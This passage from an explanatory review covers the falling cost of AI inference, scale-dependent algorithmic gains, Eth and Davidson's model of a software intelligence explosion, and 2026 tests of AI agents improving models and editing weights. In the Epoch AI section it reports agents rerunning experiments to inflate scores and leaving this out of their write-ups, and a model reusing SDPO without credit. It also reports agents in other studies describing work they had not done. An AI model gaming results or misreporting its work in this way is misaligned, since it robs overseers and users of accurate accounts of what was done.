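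Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell 13-fold a year. For example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics but 7- to 10-fold on games.

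The fall was also uneven over time. The price of a new level of performance at first dropped 75-fold a year, but two years later it was dropping 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall came from shrinking profit margins. As *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* points out, competition can lower prices only to the competitive level, while technical progress can keep lowering them.

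*The Price of Progress* tries to separate algorithmic progress from the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. It finds that the price of reaching a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year. To limit the effect of competition, it considers only open models, which any company may host, and then divides by the fall in hardware prices. This leaves an estimated threefold improvement a year from algorithmic progress.

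In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index for the whole market from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. The price of a particular model fell by only about 10% a year. After adjusting for the quality of the models on sale, Zhu found that prices roughly halved each year, a much slower fall than Roodman and Bye found by following the cheapest model at each score. The price per completed task stopped falling, because the amount of text that reasoning models generated grew faster than its price fell. The quality adjustment depends heavily on which tests are used. When Zhu dropped the tests whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the index moved by 0.49 log points a year, against a total fall of 0.73 a year.

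The 13-fold figure is therefore a poor guide to how quickly training becomes affordable. For tasks that resemble test questions, it is a better guide to how cheaply a company could run an AI that can already do them.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

A yearly average doesn't show which inventions saved compute, or whether they saved it for everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated both questions in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They estimate that the trend Ho and colleagues measured amounts to a 22,000-fold gain in compute efficiency between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of that gain, they trained small transformers, replaced one modern component at a time with an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

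No single component in these tests saved as much as a factor of two. The optimizer and the normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a manageable range, helped most. Common schedules for adjusting the learning rate made almost no difference. The savings overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the move to the transformer, gave a predicted total of 21.7-fold, but Gundlach and colleagues measured only 7.9-fold when they combined the changes. Adding published estimates for improvements they did not test, including better data, raised the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

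Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by varying the size of the models. Before the transformer, most language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one word at a time. The researchers trained LSTMs and transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million weights. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

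A little algebra explains why the gap grows. For each design, the loss above the unavoidable minimum falls with compute C roughly as C^(−b), where b measures how much the design benefits from more compute. If the old design has exponent b₁ and the new one b₂, then matching the old design at compute C takes an amount proportional to C^(b₁/b₂). The saving is therefore proportional to

C^(1 − b₁/b₂)

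When the exponents are equal, the saving is the same at every scale. If b₁ were 0.08 and b₂ were 0.10, the saving would grow as C^0.2, and each hundredfold increase in compute would multiply it by about 2.5. Removing the improvements to transformers since 2017 barely changed the exponent, so those improvements seem to help small and large models about equally.

A change in how developers divided compute between model size and training data also saved more compute at larger scales. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised using most of any extra compute for a larger model. In 2022, DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study found that developers should increase model size and data in equal proportion. The old advice did little harm at the scale where OpenAI had tested it, but it wasted more compute as models grew.

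Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Source of gain | Estimated saving in compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| All other improvements counted | 2.6-fold |
| Together | about 3,360-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, the top two rows account for 88% of the gain. The total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data could explain the gap, or many small inventions that Gundlach and colleagues did not count.

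This also explains why a single figure for an invention can mislead. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer improved efficiency by a factor of 7.2, while Gundlach and colleagues get 77 at the scale of 2017 and 352 at the scale of 2023. Efficiency can also seem to improve steadily without a steady supply of inventions. In a mixture-of-experts transformer, only part of the network works on each word. A series of ever-larger transformers of this kind seems to improve in efficiency by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, even though each is only about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes observers mistaking one invention, whose advantage grows with compute, for a succession of new ones.

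The large totals are extrapolations. Gundlach and colleagues extended fits that start at 10¹⁶ FLOP to about a million times that compute, so a small error in the LSTM's exponent would change the totals a great deal. LSTMs might also have done better if researchers had spent years carefully tuning them at large scale, as they did with transformers. The study ends in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and reasoning. By an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, reasoning helped about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but made each use much more expensive.

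### What small developers gain

When an invention saves more compute at larger scales, the developers with the most compute gain the most from it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress at 10¹⁶ FLOP may have been only about 20-fold over a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to hardware. Companies at the frontier gained by a factor of thousands or tens of thousands. A small group with little hardware that relied on clever methods to keep up would have fallen further behind.

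But one H100 can do 10¹⁶ FLOP in ten seconds. The two-week run on ten H100s that Byrnes has in mind would come close to the scale at which the estimated saving is 3,360-fold, so a group with ten chips can already get nearly all the scale-dependent gains in this study. The finding is reassuring about small actors only if the next large improvement has its main effect at a still higher scale, such as 10²⁶ FLOP. It also provides little evidence about the brain-like design that Byrnes expects.

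Scale-dependent inventions are also hard to recognize early. A method that is slightly worse in a small experiment might be much better in a large one, so a group without large computers could discard it. Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute, whether from regulation or a chip shortage, could slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the idea in a simple model. Economists usually treat an AI's capability C as the product of its algorithms A and its training compute T, so that better algorithms always help:

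C = A × T

An extreme alternative is

C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) means whichever of the two is smaller. Suppose T is 100. Improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, from 5,000 to 10,000. Improving A from 100 to 1,000 does nothing until the developer gets more compute. An AI that invented wonderful algorithms would then have to wait for chips.

Another reading of the evidence, from the same paper, is that developers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to have large computers, and that they would have looked for methods suited to their existing machines if compute had stayed fixed. The 31-fold gain in the NanoGPT speedrun gives this some support. Part of the gain came from keeping the chips busier, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that little remains to be found at small scale. The past record can't settle which reading is right,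 because total compute grew throughout.

### A model of the software feedback loop

The same uncertainty affects predictions of what would happen if AI took over AI research. In the Forethought report *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) model this scenario. They assume that an AI can do every part of the research and that its hardware stays fixed.

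In the simplest version of these models, one AI writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AIs. The easy discoveries come first, so the next doubling takes more papers. If it takes six, two AIs need three months to write them. If the following one takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months. Progress slows down because the problems get harder faster than the workforce grows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two AIs finish them in a month and a half, and each later doubling is quicker still.

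Eth and Davidson count software as having doubled when a company can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same hardware, or when the AI becomes better at research by an equivalent amount. They define *r* as the number of times software doubles when the total research effort spent on it doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling total effort doubles software twice, making it four times as good.

The length of each doubling follows from this definition:

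1. One doubling of software requires 1/*r* doublings of total effort, so total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*).
2. The effort that goes into each software doubling is therefore 2^(1/*r*) times the effort that went into the one before.
3. The AI workforce doubles along with the software, so it gets through twice as much work in a month.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the previous one.

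With *r* = 2, the factor is 2^(−1/2), or about 0.71. With *r* = 0.5, it is 2¹ = 2. With *r* = 1, it is exactly 1, and software keeps doubling at a constant pace. Starting from a first doubling that takes six months, the times are as follows:

| Software compared with the start | Months taken, *r* = 2 | Total months, *r* = 2 | Months taken, *r* = 0.5 | Total months, *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
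| 2 times | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 times | 4.2 | 10.2 | 12 | 18 |
| 8 times | 3.0 | 13.2 | 24 | 42 |
| 16 times | 2.1 | 15.4 | 48 | 90 |
| 32 times | 1.5 | 16.9 | 96 | 186 |

A 32-fold improvement takes less than a year and a half in one case and more than 15 years in the other. *r* can't stay at 2 forever, because the doublings would become so short that infinitely many would fit into the first 20.5 months. Any fixed set of chips has some best possible program, so *r* must fall toward zero as software approaches that limit, but nobody knows how far away the limit is.

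Eth and Davidson estimate a doubling time of roughly six months for today's human-led research. They expect the first doubling to be much shorter once AI does all the work, because the computers that trained a leading model in 2025 could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. The effective workforce might be smaller, however. If the first capable AI had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

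As an illustration, they assume an initial doubling time of one month. Even with *r* = 0.7, software would then improve about 30-fold in the first year before slowing further. They consider this roughly comparable to how much leading AI systems now improve each year from software and hardware combined. If governments froze the supply of chips at that point, systems already powerful enough to do AI research might therefore still improve by about as much as leading systems now do in a year.

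The model does not account for how rarely ten people achieve in one month what one person could achieve in ten months. Allowing for this would bring both the fast and the slow cases closer to the constant pace of *r* = 1. Eth and Davidson expect the problem to be smaller for AI systems, which can share information more easily than people.

### How large r might be

Researchers can estimate *r* from historical data by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. If efficiency doubled every 9 months while total effort doubled every 12.6 months, *r* would be 12.6 ÷ 9 = 1.4. Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition is also 1.4, measuring effort by the number of people publishing in the field. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is 0.8 to 2.4, so the data can't rule out a slowdown.

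Epoch AI's central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimization), 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson's rough calculation for algorithms in general suggests an *r* of around 4, since the median algorithm for large problems improved by 28% a year while the number of programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%.

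They then adjusted these figures by judgment, and the adjustments are about as large as the effect they were trying to detect. Training efficiency doesn't include improvements made after training, which might double *r*, or new abilities, which might double it again, so their best guess rose to between 1 and 4. Because past research took place while compute was growing quickly, and hardware is fixed in the scenario, they then lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2, which spans the critical value of 1.

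Eth and Davidson suggested research into whether growing hardware had made advances such as the transformer possible. Gundlach and colleagues supplied some evidence on this later the same year. If the 22,000-fold gain implied an *r* of 2, replacing it with the 76-fold gain available at small scale would reduce *r* to about 0.9, and progress would slow down. Replacing it with the 3,360-fold gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would leave *r* at about 1.6. The effect on *r* therefore depends heavily on how large the computers are when growth stops. A leading company would hold its hardware fixed at a very high level, where past inventions work well, but it could no longer count on inventions that need even more hardware.

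### Whether experiments would run short of compute

Davidson points out that extra copies of an AI add no chips. This matters most when hardware is fixed, because most of the copies working as researchers might have to wait for their experiments.

Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software also lets researchers run experiments with less compute. If somebody found a way to train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. But the useful size may grow too. When the best model is far beyond GPT-3, researchers might no longer learn much about how to improve it from an experiment on something like GPT-3. The number of useful experiments rises only if the compute needed for an experiment of a given size falls faster than the required size grows.

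Researchers could also run small experiments and extrapolate. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its compute. Extrapolation is less reliable for scale-dependent inventions, because their main benefit may not show up in a small test. Still, Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's steeper curve with models of fewer than 30 million weights by training at several sizes. But they knew in advance which design to test. An AI searching among thousands of unfamiliar designs would have to train models at several sizes for each promising one.

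A large AI workforce might also waste less compute. It could check each experiment for mistakes before running it, study every result thoroughly, and stop a run as soon as the answer was clear. It could also concentrate on prompts and on the software that lets a model use tools, where experiments need little compute. Eth and Davidson even mention a return to AI that programmers design by hand instead of training. This is close to the self-rewriting AI discussed on LessWrong and faces the same doubts about how much of thinking could be written as code.

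These replies make it plausible that research would continue without new chips, but not that it would keep accelerating. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that fixed hardware could make discoveries run out faster. In the past, each larger generation of computers gave researchers new easy improvements that nobody had tried at that scale. A company with a fixed number of chips would use up the easy improvements without getting a new set.

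### Whether training would take too long

If every new generation of AI needed months of training from scratch, even brilliant researchers would spend most of their time waiting.

Companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If methods became 30 times more efficient, a company could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still put ten times as much effective compute into the new model. If each run took a fixed fraction *k* of the time of the previous one, the total time for any number of runs would stay below the length of the first run divided by 1 − *k*. With a first run of two months, that limit is eight months for *k* = 0.75 and 20 months for *k* = 0.9.

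Efficiency gains that a company uses to shorten training runs can't also be used to make a better model. Progress would accelerate only if *r* stayed above 1 after accounting for the gains used to shorten training. Companies could avoid some of the delay by improving a model without retraining it, or by continuing to train the existing model. Davidson's calculations suggest that the need for training would make the period between full automation of AI research and strongly superhuman AI up to three times as long, but would not prevent the acceleration.

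Taking both bottlenecks into account, Eth and Davidson estimated a 30% to 60% chance that software progress would accelerate on fixed hardware once AI could do all AI research. They were reluctant to publish the numbers because readers might rely on them too heavily.

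## Experiments in which AI agents redesign or improve models

Eth and Davidson's forecast starts from an AI that can do every part of AI research. In 2026 several groups tested how close today's agents come to doing this. An agent is a language model that works through a long task on its own, writing programs, running them and reading the results. Some groups gave agents a model to improve, and others gave them an open research question. The results range from an AI that raised its own mathematics score to papers that human experts rejected outright.

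### An agent that adds code to a network in training

The experiment that comes closest to an AI redesigning itself is in doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), a company's report on its own method. Ordinary training changes only the weights. doubleAI put an agent inside the training run and let it change the architecture, the data and the learning algorithm too, while the network was still learning. The process goes roughly as follows:

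1. The agent reads the network's internal numbers and looks for something the network is failing to learn.
2. It writes small programs that might supply what is missing, and ranks them.
3. It inserts the best program into the network as a new layer, which doubleAI calls a code layer.
4. Ordinary training continues around the new layer, and also sets how much the network relies on it.

The agent had to make its own tools for finding the gaps. One of the main ones is the "phantom gradient". In training, a gradient measures how the error would change if a number in the network changed slightly. doubleAI describes the phantom gradient as a measure of unmet demand, meaning it shows where the network needs something its existing parts don't provide.

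doubleAI's reason for adding code is that ordinary training settles for whatever reduces the error fastest, which is often a shortcut that works only on the training data. A program applies the same rule to every input. A network that has practiced sorting short lists may fail on a longer one, whereas a sorting program will sort a list of any length.

doubleAI reports four experiments. In one, the agent worked on nanochat, a small open-source language model, where it discovered the phantom gradient and wrote several layers. One of these layers lets the network use its own recent errors to correct itself.

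Another experiment compared layers that the agent had added during training with the same layers included from the start. The timing mattered, and doubleAI concludes that adding them gradually is necessary. If that holds more widely, somebody training a copy of the finished design from scratch would need to know when to add each layer to get the full benefit.

The largest gain came on CLRS-Text, a collection of problems that classical computer algorithms solve. A transformer trained on these problems could solve them at the sizes in its training data but usually failed at sizes in between. Training it for twice as long didn't help. Code layers raised its accuracy on the in-between sizes from 33% to 79%.

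In the remaining experiment, the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was both the agent and the model it tried to improve. Its accuracy on the 2026 problems of two difficult high school mathematics contests rose from 64% to 71% with a code layer that reads the model's internal numbers. This is a gain of roughly four problems out of about 60, so chance could account for some of it.

doubleAI calls many of the layers "alien", by which it means that they look unlike what a human engineer would normally put in a network. Its example is a layer that computes gradients while the model is producing an answer. Normally the network produces its output first, and a separate training procedure then computes the gradients and adjusts the weights. The alien layer does a small part of that work inside the network and uses the result to correct itself along the way. Human researchers have built layers on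 similar lines, under the name test-time training, so the idea is unusual but not beyond people. Whether anyone could follow a network full of such layers is a separate question.

These are early results, as doubleAI acknowledges, and a company has an incentive to pick experiments that suit its method. CLRS-Text suits it especially well because every problem has a short program that solves it, and an agent that writes code has probably seen most of those programs in textbooks. In that respect the gain is like replacing a network's modular addition with one line of code. Like the commenter who objected to the LessWrong scenario of an AI rewriting itself as code, doubleAI says that programs can express rules but not the countless statistical patterns in a large body of data, which its agent leaves to the network.

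The main results are also gains in accuracy, while premise 2 is about compute. The failure of the longer training run suggests that code layers can supply something that twice the compute would not. But a fair estimate of the compute saved would have to include what the agent used. And a model that scores seven points higher in mathematics is not necessarily better at improving itself, which a software feedback loop would require.

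### Editing a finished model

In two other experiments published in November 2026, an AI changed a finished model's weights directly, without a training run. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* that researchers at MIT asked GPT-6 Astra to edit Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model with about 800 million weights. In their best result with a language model, Astra changed about 130,000 weights, or 0.016% of the total, and the model's score on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

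In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), by a team led by Jiajun Fan, a model with 27 billion weights edited its own weights. Faisal (2026) describes how it did this in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*. Some of the model's answers had reached the length limit before arriving at a conclusion. The model identified a pattern in its internal numbers that separated these answers from the finished ones, and it weakened that pattern in its weights. It then answered about 32 more of 490 new problems correctly, a gain of 6.6 percentage points. The researchers had set the test in advance, and a second, independent editing session also produced a significant gain.

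A limit on training compute would not cover either edit, which is the concern raised in the LessWrong scenario. But the size of the changes suggests that the gains from such edits are limited. The 27-billion-weight model evidently knew how to solve the extra problems but was failing to finish them. Altering 130,000 numbers also seems unlikely to teach a network much mathematics, so Astra probably removed an obstacle to something the small model could already do. Edits like these can recover wasted ability, but there may be little more to gain after that.

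### Asking agents for a new training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a stricter test from Epoch AI that sets agents a target people have already reached. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars, to develop a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing one, without internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method from human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

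Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But it also slowed training, and when Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If chance typically moves a run's score up or down by a point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will score about a point and a half above average. The models' transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol's write-up left them out. Anyone who wanted to use the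 research would have to check all of it, which would cancel much of the time saved.

Epoch AI then tried newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by rebuilding part of SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 started to build it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the models matched the original result, so a lack of ideas cannot fully explain why they fell short.

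The comparison is hard for the agents, perhaps unfairly so. SDPO is one successful method among the many that people have tried, and most human researchers would probably also fail to match it with 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet. The comparison also uses only one paper. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but add that models from a year earlier would have done far worse than recent ones.

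This result differs from doubleAI's partly because AI research draws on several abilities and the two tests measure different ones. Tuning a known method means adjusting its settings or combining existing parts until it works better. Choosing experiments well means picking the trials most worth running and drawing the right conclusions from them. Inventing a method means finding a new way to build or train a model. doubleAI's agent did some inventing, in places where a short program was enough. Epoch AI's test required a general training method, and the two models mostly tuned known methods instead.

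### Tuning a known method

The simplest experiment of this kind is autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. The agent gets one file of code that trains a small language model. It edits the file, trains the model for five minutes, and checks the score. If the score has improved, it keeps the edit. Otherwise, it goes back to the previous version. It then tries another edit. The agent can run twelve trials an hour, or nearly a hundred overnight.

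The agent is allowed to change anything in the file, including the architecture and the optimizer. But *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which the agent's edits behaved like a search for good hyperparameters, the settings such as batch size that engineers choose before training. Two older search programs that use no language model found better settings.

Agents have done better on other tuning problems. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI method, TTT-Discover, that wrote code for one calculation in AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. The code was more than 15% faster than the best human version. The engineers who had set the problem thought its strategy was much like that of the best human entries, but better executed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a survey of such experiments by Kirgis, Kapoor and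 colleagues (2026), cites a report by the company Prime Intellect that its agents beat its human baseline in the NanoGPT speedrun by searching through training configurations on a large scale.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D* counts the Muon optimizer as one of the speedrun's deep contributions. Muon came from original human research and cut the training time by 21%, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. An agent that only tuned the old optimizer's settings would not have found Muon, however many trials it ran.

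Chi and colleagues designed AI4AI-Bench to find out whether agents change more than settings. It contains ten research projects, each with its own training method, such as reinforcement learning for a language model or a way of removing unneeded weights. The agent has four hours on one B300, a newer Nvidia chip than the H100, to improve the method. A fresh computer then runs the agent's code from the beginning for up to 12 hours, and a program that the agent cannot access scores the resulting model. The original code goes through the same procedure.

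Because the ten projects use different measures, Chi and colleagues convert every result to a scale on which the original method scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. They tested six AI systems at various levels of reasoning effort, in 290 attempts overall. The average score was 0.166. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250, about a sixth of the way from the original method to a perfect result. In 124 of the attempts, the agent ended with a method worse than the original or with nothing that worked.

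Scores on this scale are low partly because of how it defines a perfect result, which is often out of reach. One project trains a language model with 1.5 billion weights to write programs, and a perfect score would require solving every problem in a demanding test. No improvement in the training method could get such a small model to do that. The number of attempts that made things worse is more informative because it doesn't depend on how a perfect score is defined.

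Chi and colleagues also had a language model sort the submissions by what they changed. Of the 263 it could classify, 141 changed only how the training ran, such as its length or hyperparameters. The other 122 changed how the model learned, such as the error it was trained to reduce or the data it learned from. Submissions in this second group scored 0.226 on average, against 0.126 for the first. Agents made such changes more often when they reasoned for longer, in 8% of submissions at the lowest reasoning setting and 64% at the highest. Stronger systems also made more of these changes, so the difference in scores doesn't prove that the changes caused it.

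One of the projects uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve board puzzles. The agents with perfect scores instead wrote a solver, used it to label every position with the best move, and trained the model to imitate those moves. This was a clever change to how the model learns, but imitation is an old technique, and this version works only where somebody can write a solver.

Another project removes weights from a trained language model in a single step so that the model needs less compute to run. One agent added two further rounds of training to repair the damage, and the model's perplexity fell from 53.4 to about 13. This is a large improvement, but part of it came from using compute that the original method, which involves no training, was designed to avoid.

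### Choosing experiments

Agents that learned more from each experiment would ease the shortage of compute for research without more hardware. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) set out to measure this ability, which researchers often call research taste.

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new tasks, including choosing data for pretraining and making a model resist hostile prompts. The AI under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, but doesn't write the code. A second AI, the same in every run, carries out the experiments on a single H100 GPU. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing or 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to do the same job with the same second AI. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard.

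The main result is each AI's compute multiplier, which is the number of GPU-hours the best expert needs to reach a given score divided by the number the AI needs. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and a run with a human expert cost $9,123.

This multiplier measures how efficiently a researcher uses compute for experiments. It doesn't measure how much compute the resulting model needs, so an agent with a multiplier of 2.3 could still produce a model that takes as much compute to train as the expert's.

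The efficiency multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that, so the models now reach a good answer much sooner. The quality of their final results, regardless of the compute they use, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. At these rates, efficiency would increase 16-fold in a year, while the quality of final results would improve by a factor of about 1.8.

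When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into an existing forecasting model, the model's probability that better research taste alone could sustain an acceleration rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, since it assumes that the trend on eight small tasks also holds for frontier research.

The models succeed partly because they have a clear score to aim at. Jaffe and Sherburn tested two models on a variation of four of the tasks, in which the AI didn't know how its work would be scored and had to devise its own measure. The models' multipliers fell by about half or a little more, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The experts had known how their work would be scored, so a comparison under the same conditions would probably look better for the AI.

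The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. The best human researchers began by measuring how much results varied between repeated runs of the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. This weakness matters more when agents work without a reliable outside score, as they did when they wrote up their own results for Epoch AI.

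More thinking can replace some experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while it waited for results. It often wrote down its predictions and decided in advance when it would stop a failing run. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38 and its cost by 53%, but the confidence interval is wide enough that there may have been no improvement. In a separate test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and from earlier results. The best models closed about half the gap between a simple guess and the most accurate prediction that random variation allows. An agent that could predict most results would need to run only the experiments with uncertain outcomes.

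The studies above gave agents research problems that somebody had already chosen. *rTaste* (2026) instead gave agents a recent paper and had them propose five cheap follow-up experiments. Teams of agents did not propose measurably better experiments than a single agent, and they were worse at judging their own proposals. This is weak evidence against forecasts that thousands of copies of an AI would together match a great research institute.

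### Inventing a method and answering open questions

For TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI count inventions by searching the literature and classifying 540 of the solutions that models had submitted. "Tuned" solutions followed an existing recipe, "Composed" ones combined published parts in a new way, and "Modified" ones changed the structure of at least one part. "Invented" ones had to contain a part that did not exist in the literature, and the AI put none of the 540 in this category. It also checked about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs, including failed experiments, and found no inventions.

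The lack of inventions doesn't clearly show a limit on what AI can do, because the human experts invented nothing either. Of their solutions, 20% were Tuned, 72% were Composed and 8% were Modified. A problem that someone can make good progress on with 40 hours of one chip may not call for anything new. The count shows that models can do better than experts at such problems without inventing, but it is weak evidence of whether they could invent if they had to. Modified solutions have become more common, though. Before GPT-5.6 Sol, no model had more than one Modified solution in 30.

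Kirgis and colleagues gave agents problems that do require new ideas. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked for a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and additional credit for GPU experiments. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. Researchers from the original papers graded the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

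The agents did all the engineering. They debugged rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature well enough to impress the graders. Their first ideas resembled those of the human researchers, but they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them after the first bad results. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and kept the same direction. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

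Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts by these agents to misrepresent results, whereas the agents in Epoch AI's test were dishonest. The agents also gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. But they lacked the judgment to tell whether an idea was bad or had just been tested badly.

The graders may have judged the papers harshly, because they knew an AI had written them and they had their own answers to the same questions. But a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in nearly all the same ways. *Into the Unknown* (2026) found a similar pattern in other sciences. Nine AI agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers on problems from scientists at US national laboratories, in fields such as plasma physics and chemistry. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because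 they described work the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that didn't match its own records.

The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment could handle all the engineering, but the agents in Epoch AI's test failed even when they had the recipe. This is probably because running a method without errors is easier than making it work well. A new training method usually disappoints at first, and someone has to decide whether the problem is the idea or the implementation. When SDPO disappointed, Fable 5.1 gave up on it, although people had already shown that it works.

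How much this slows down automated AI research depends on how much of that research is open-ended, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. If most progress comes from improving a known score, agents that tune and choose experiments well could speed it up a great deal without inventing anything. Such work might produce better training data, which Ho suspects is behind most of the gains in efficiency. But the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects would require invention.

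These results also go out of date quickly. Kirgis and colleagues used a model that Anthropic has since replaced more than once. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR report that AI R&D abilities are becoming harder to measure.

### From small tests to the frontier

None of these experiments shows a large, general gain in efficiency at frontier scale, and none was big enough to show one. The table compares the compute available in each experiment with the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4. It assumes that every chip runs at full speed and that Epoch AI's GPUs are about as fast as H100s.

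| Test | Compute available | Operations | Grok 4's training used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch, one trial | 5 minutes on one chip | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 1.7 billion times as much |
| AI4AI-Bench, final run | 12 hours on one B300 | about 10²⁰ | about 5 million times as much |
| TasteVal, one attempt | 40 hours on one H100 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 3.5 million times as much |
| Epoch AI's test, one model | 3,000 GPU-hours | about 10²² | about 46,000 times as much |

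The agents in the last two tests also had to divide the compute among many experiments, so each model they trained used only part of it.

Small tests can overstate or understate a method's value, since some gains disappear in large models and others, like the transformer's, grow with compute. Because its runs last only five minutes, autoresearch would tend to select methods that work well at very small scale. That makes it a poor way to find methods for a large company, but it may work well for a hobbyist.

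Companies use agents on models they sell. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes how Sol, from a brief prompt, chose the training configurations, selected GPUs and ran the post-training script for GPT-5.6 Luna. Sol did tuning and engineering at production scale, which could save researchers a lot of time without making the training method itself more efficient. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better programs, is another example of agents used inside a laboratory.

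Larger public tests are being prepared. The OpenRSI Index, a benchmark still in preview, lists a pretraining task that takes 18,432 H100-hours per run and involves models of up to 2.5 billion weights. Each run would use about 7 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/7,500 of the number used to train Grok 4. If an agent found a much better method on this task, the result would be strong evidence that the method works at that size, but only a handful of companies own the hardware to test whether it saves as much computation at the scale of frontier models.

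## Reports from laboratories and surveys of researchers

The few companies with enough hardware to train frontier models already use AI in their research, and they publish some of the results. Their reports cover daily work on the largest models, which small experiments can't. But outsiders have trouble checking the reports, because the companies choose what to publish and also sell the systems they describe.

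### How AlphaEvolve searches for better programs

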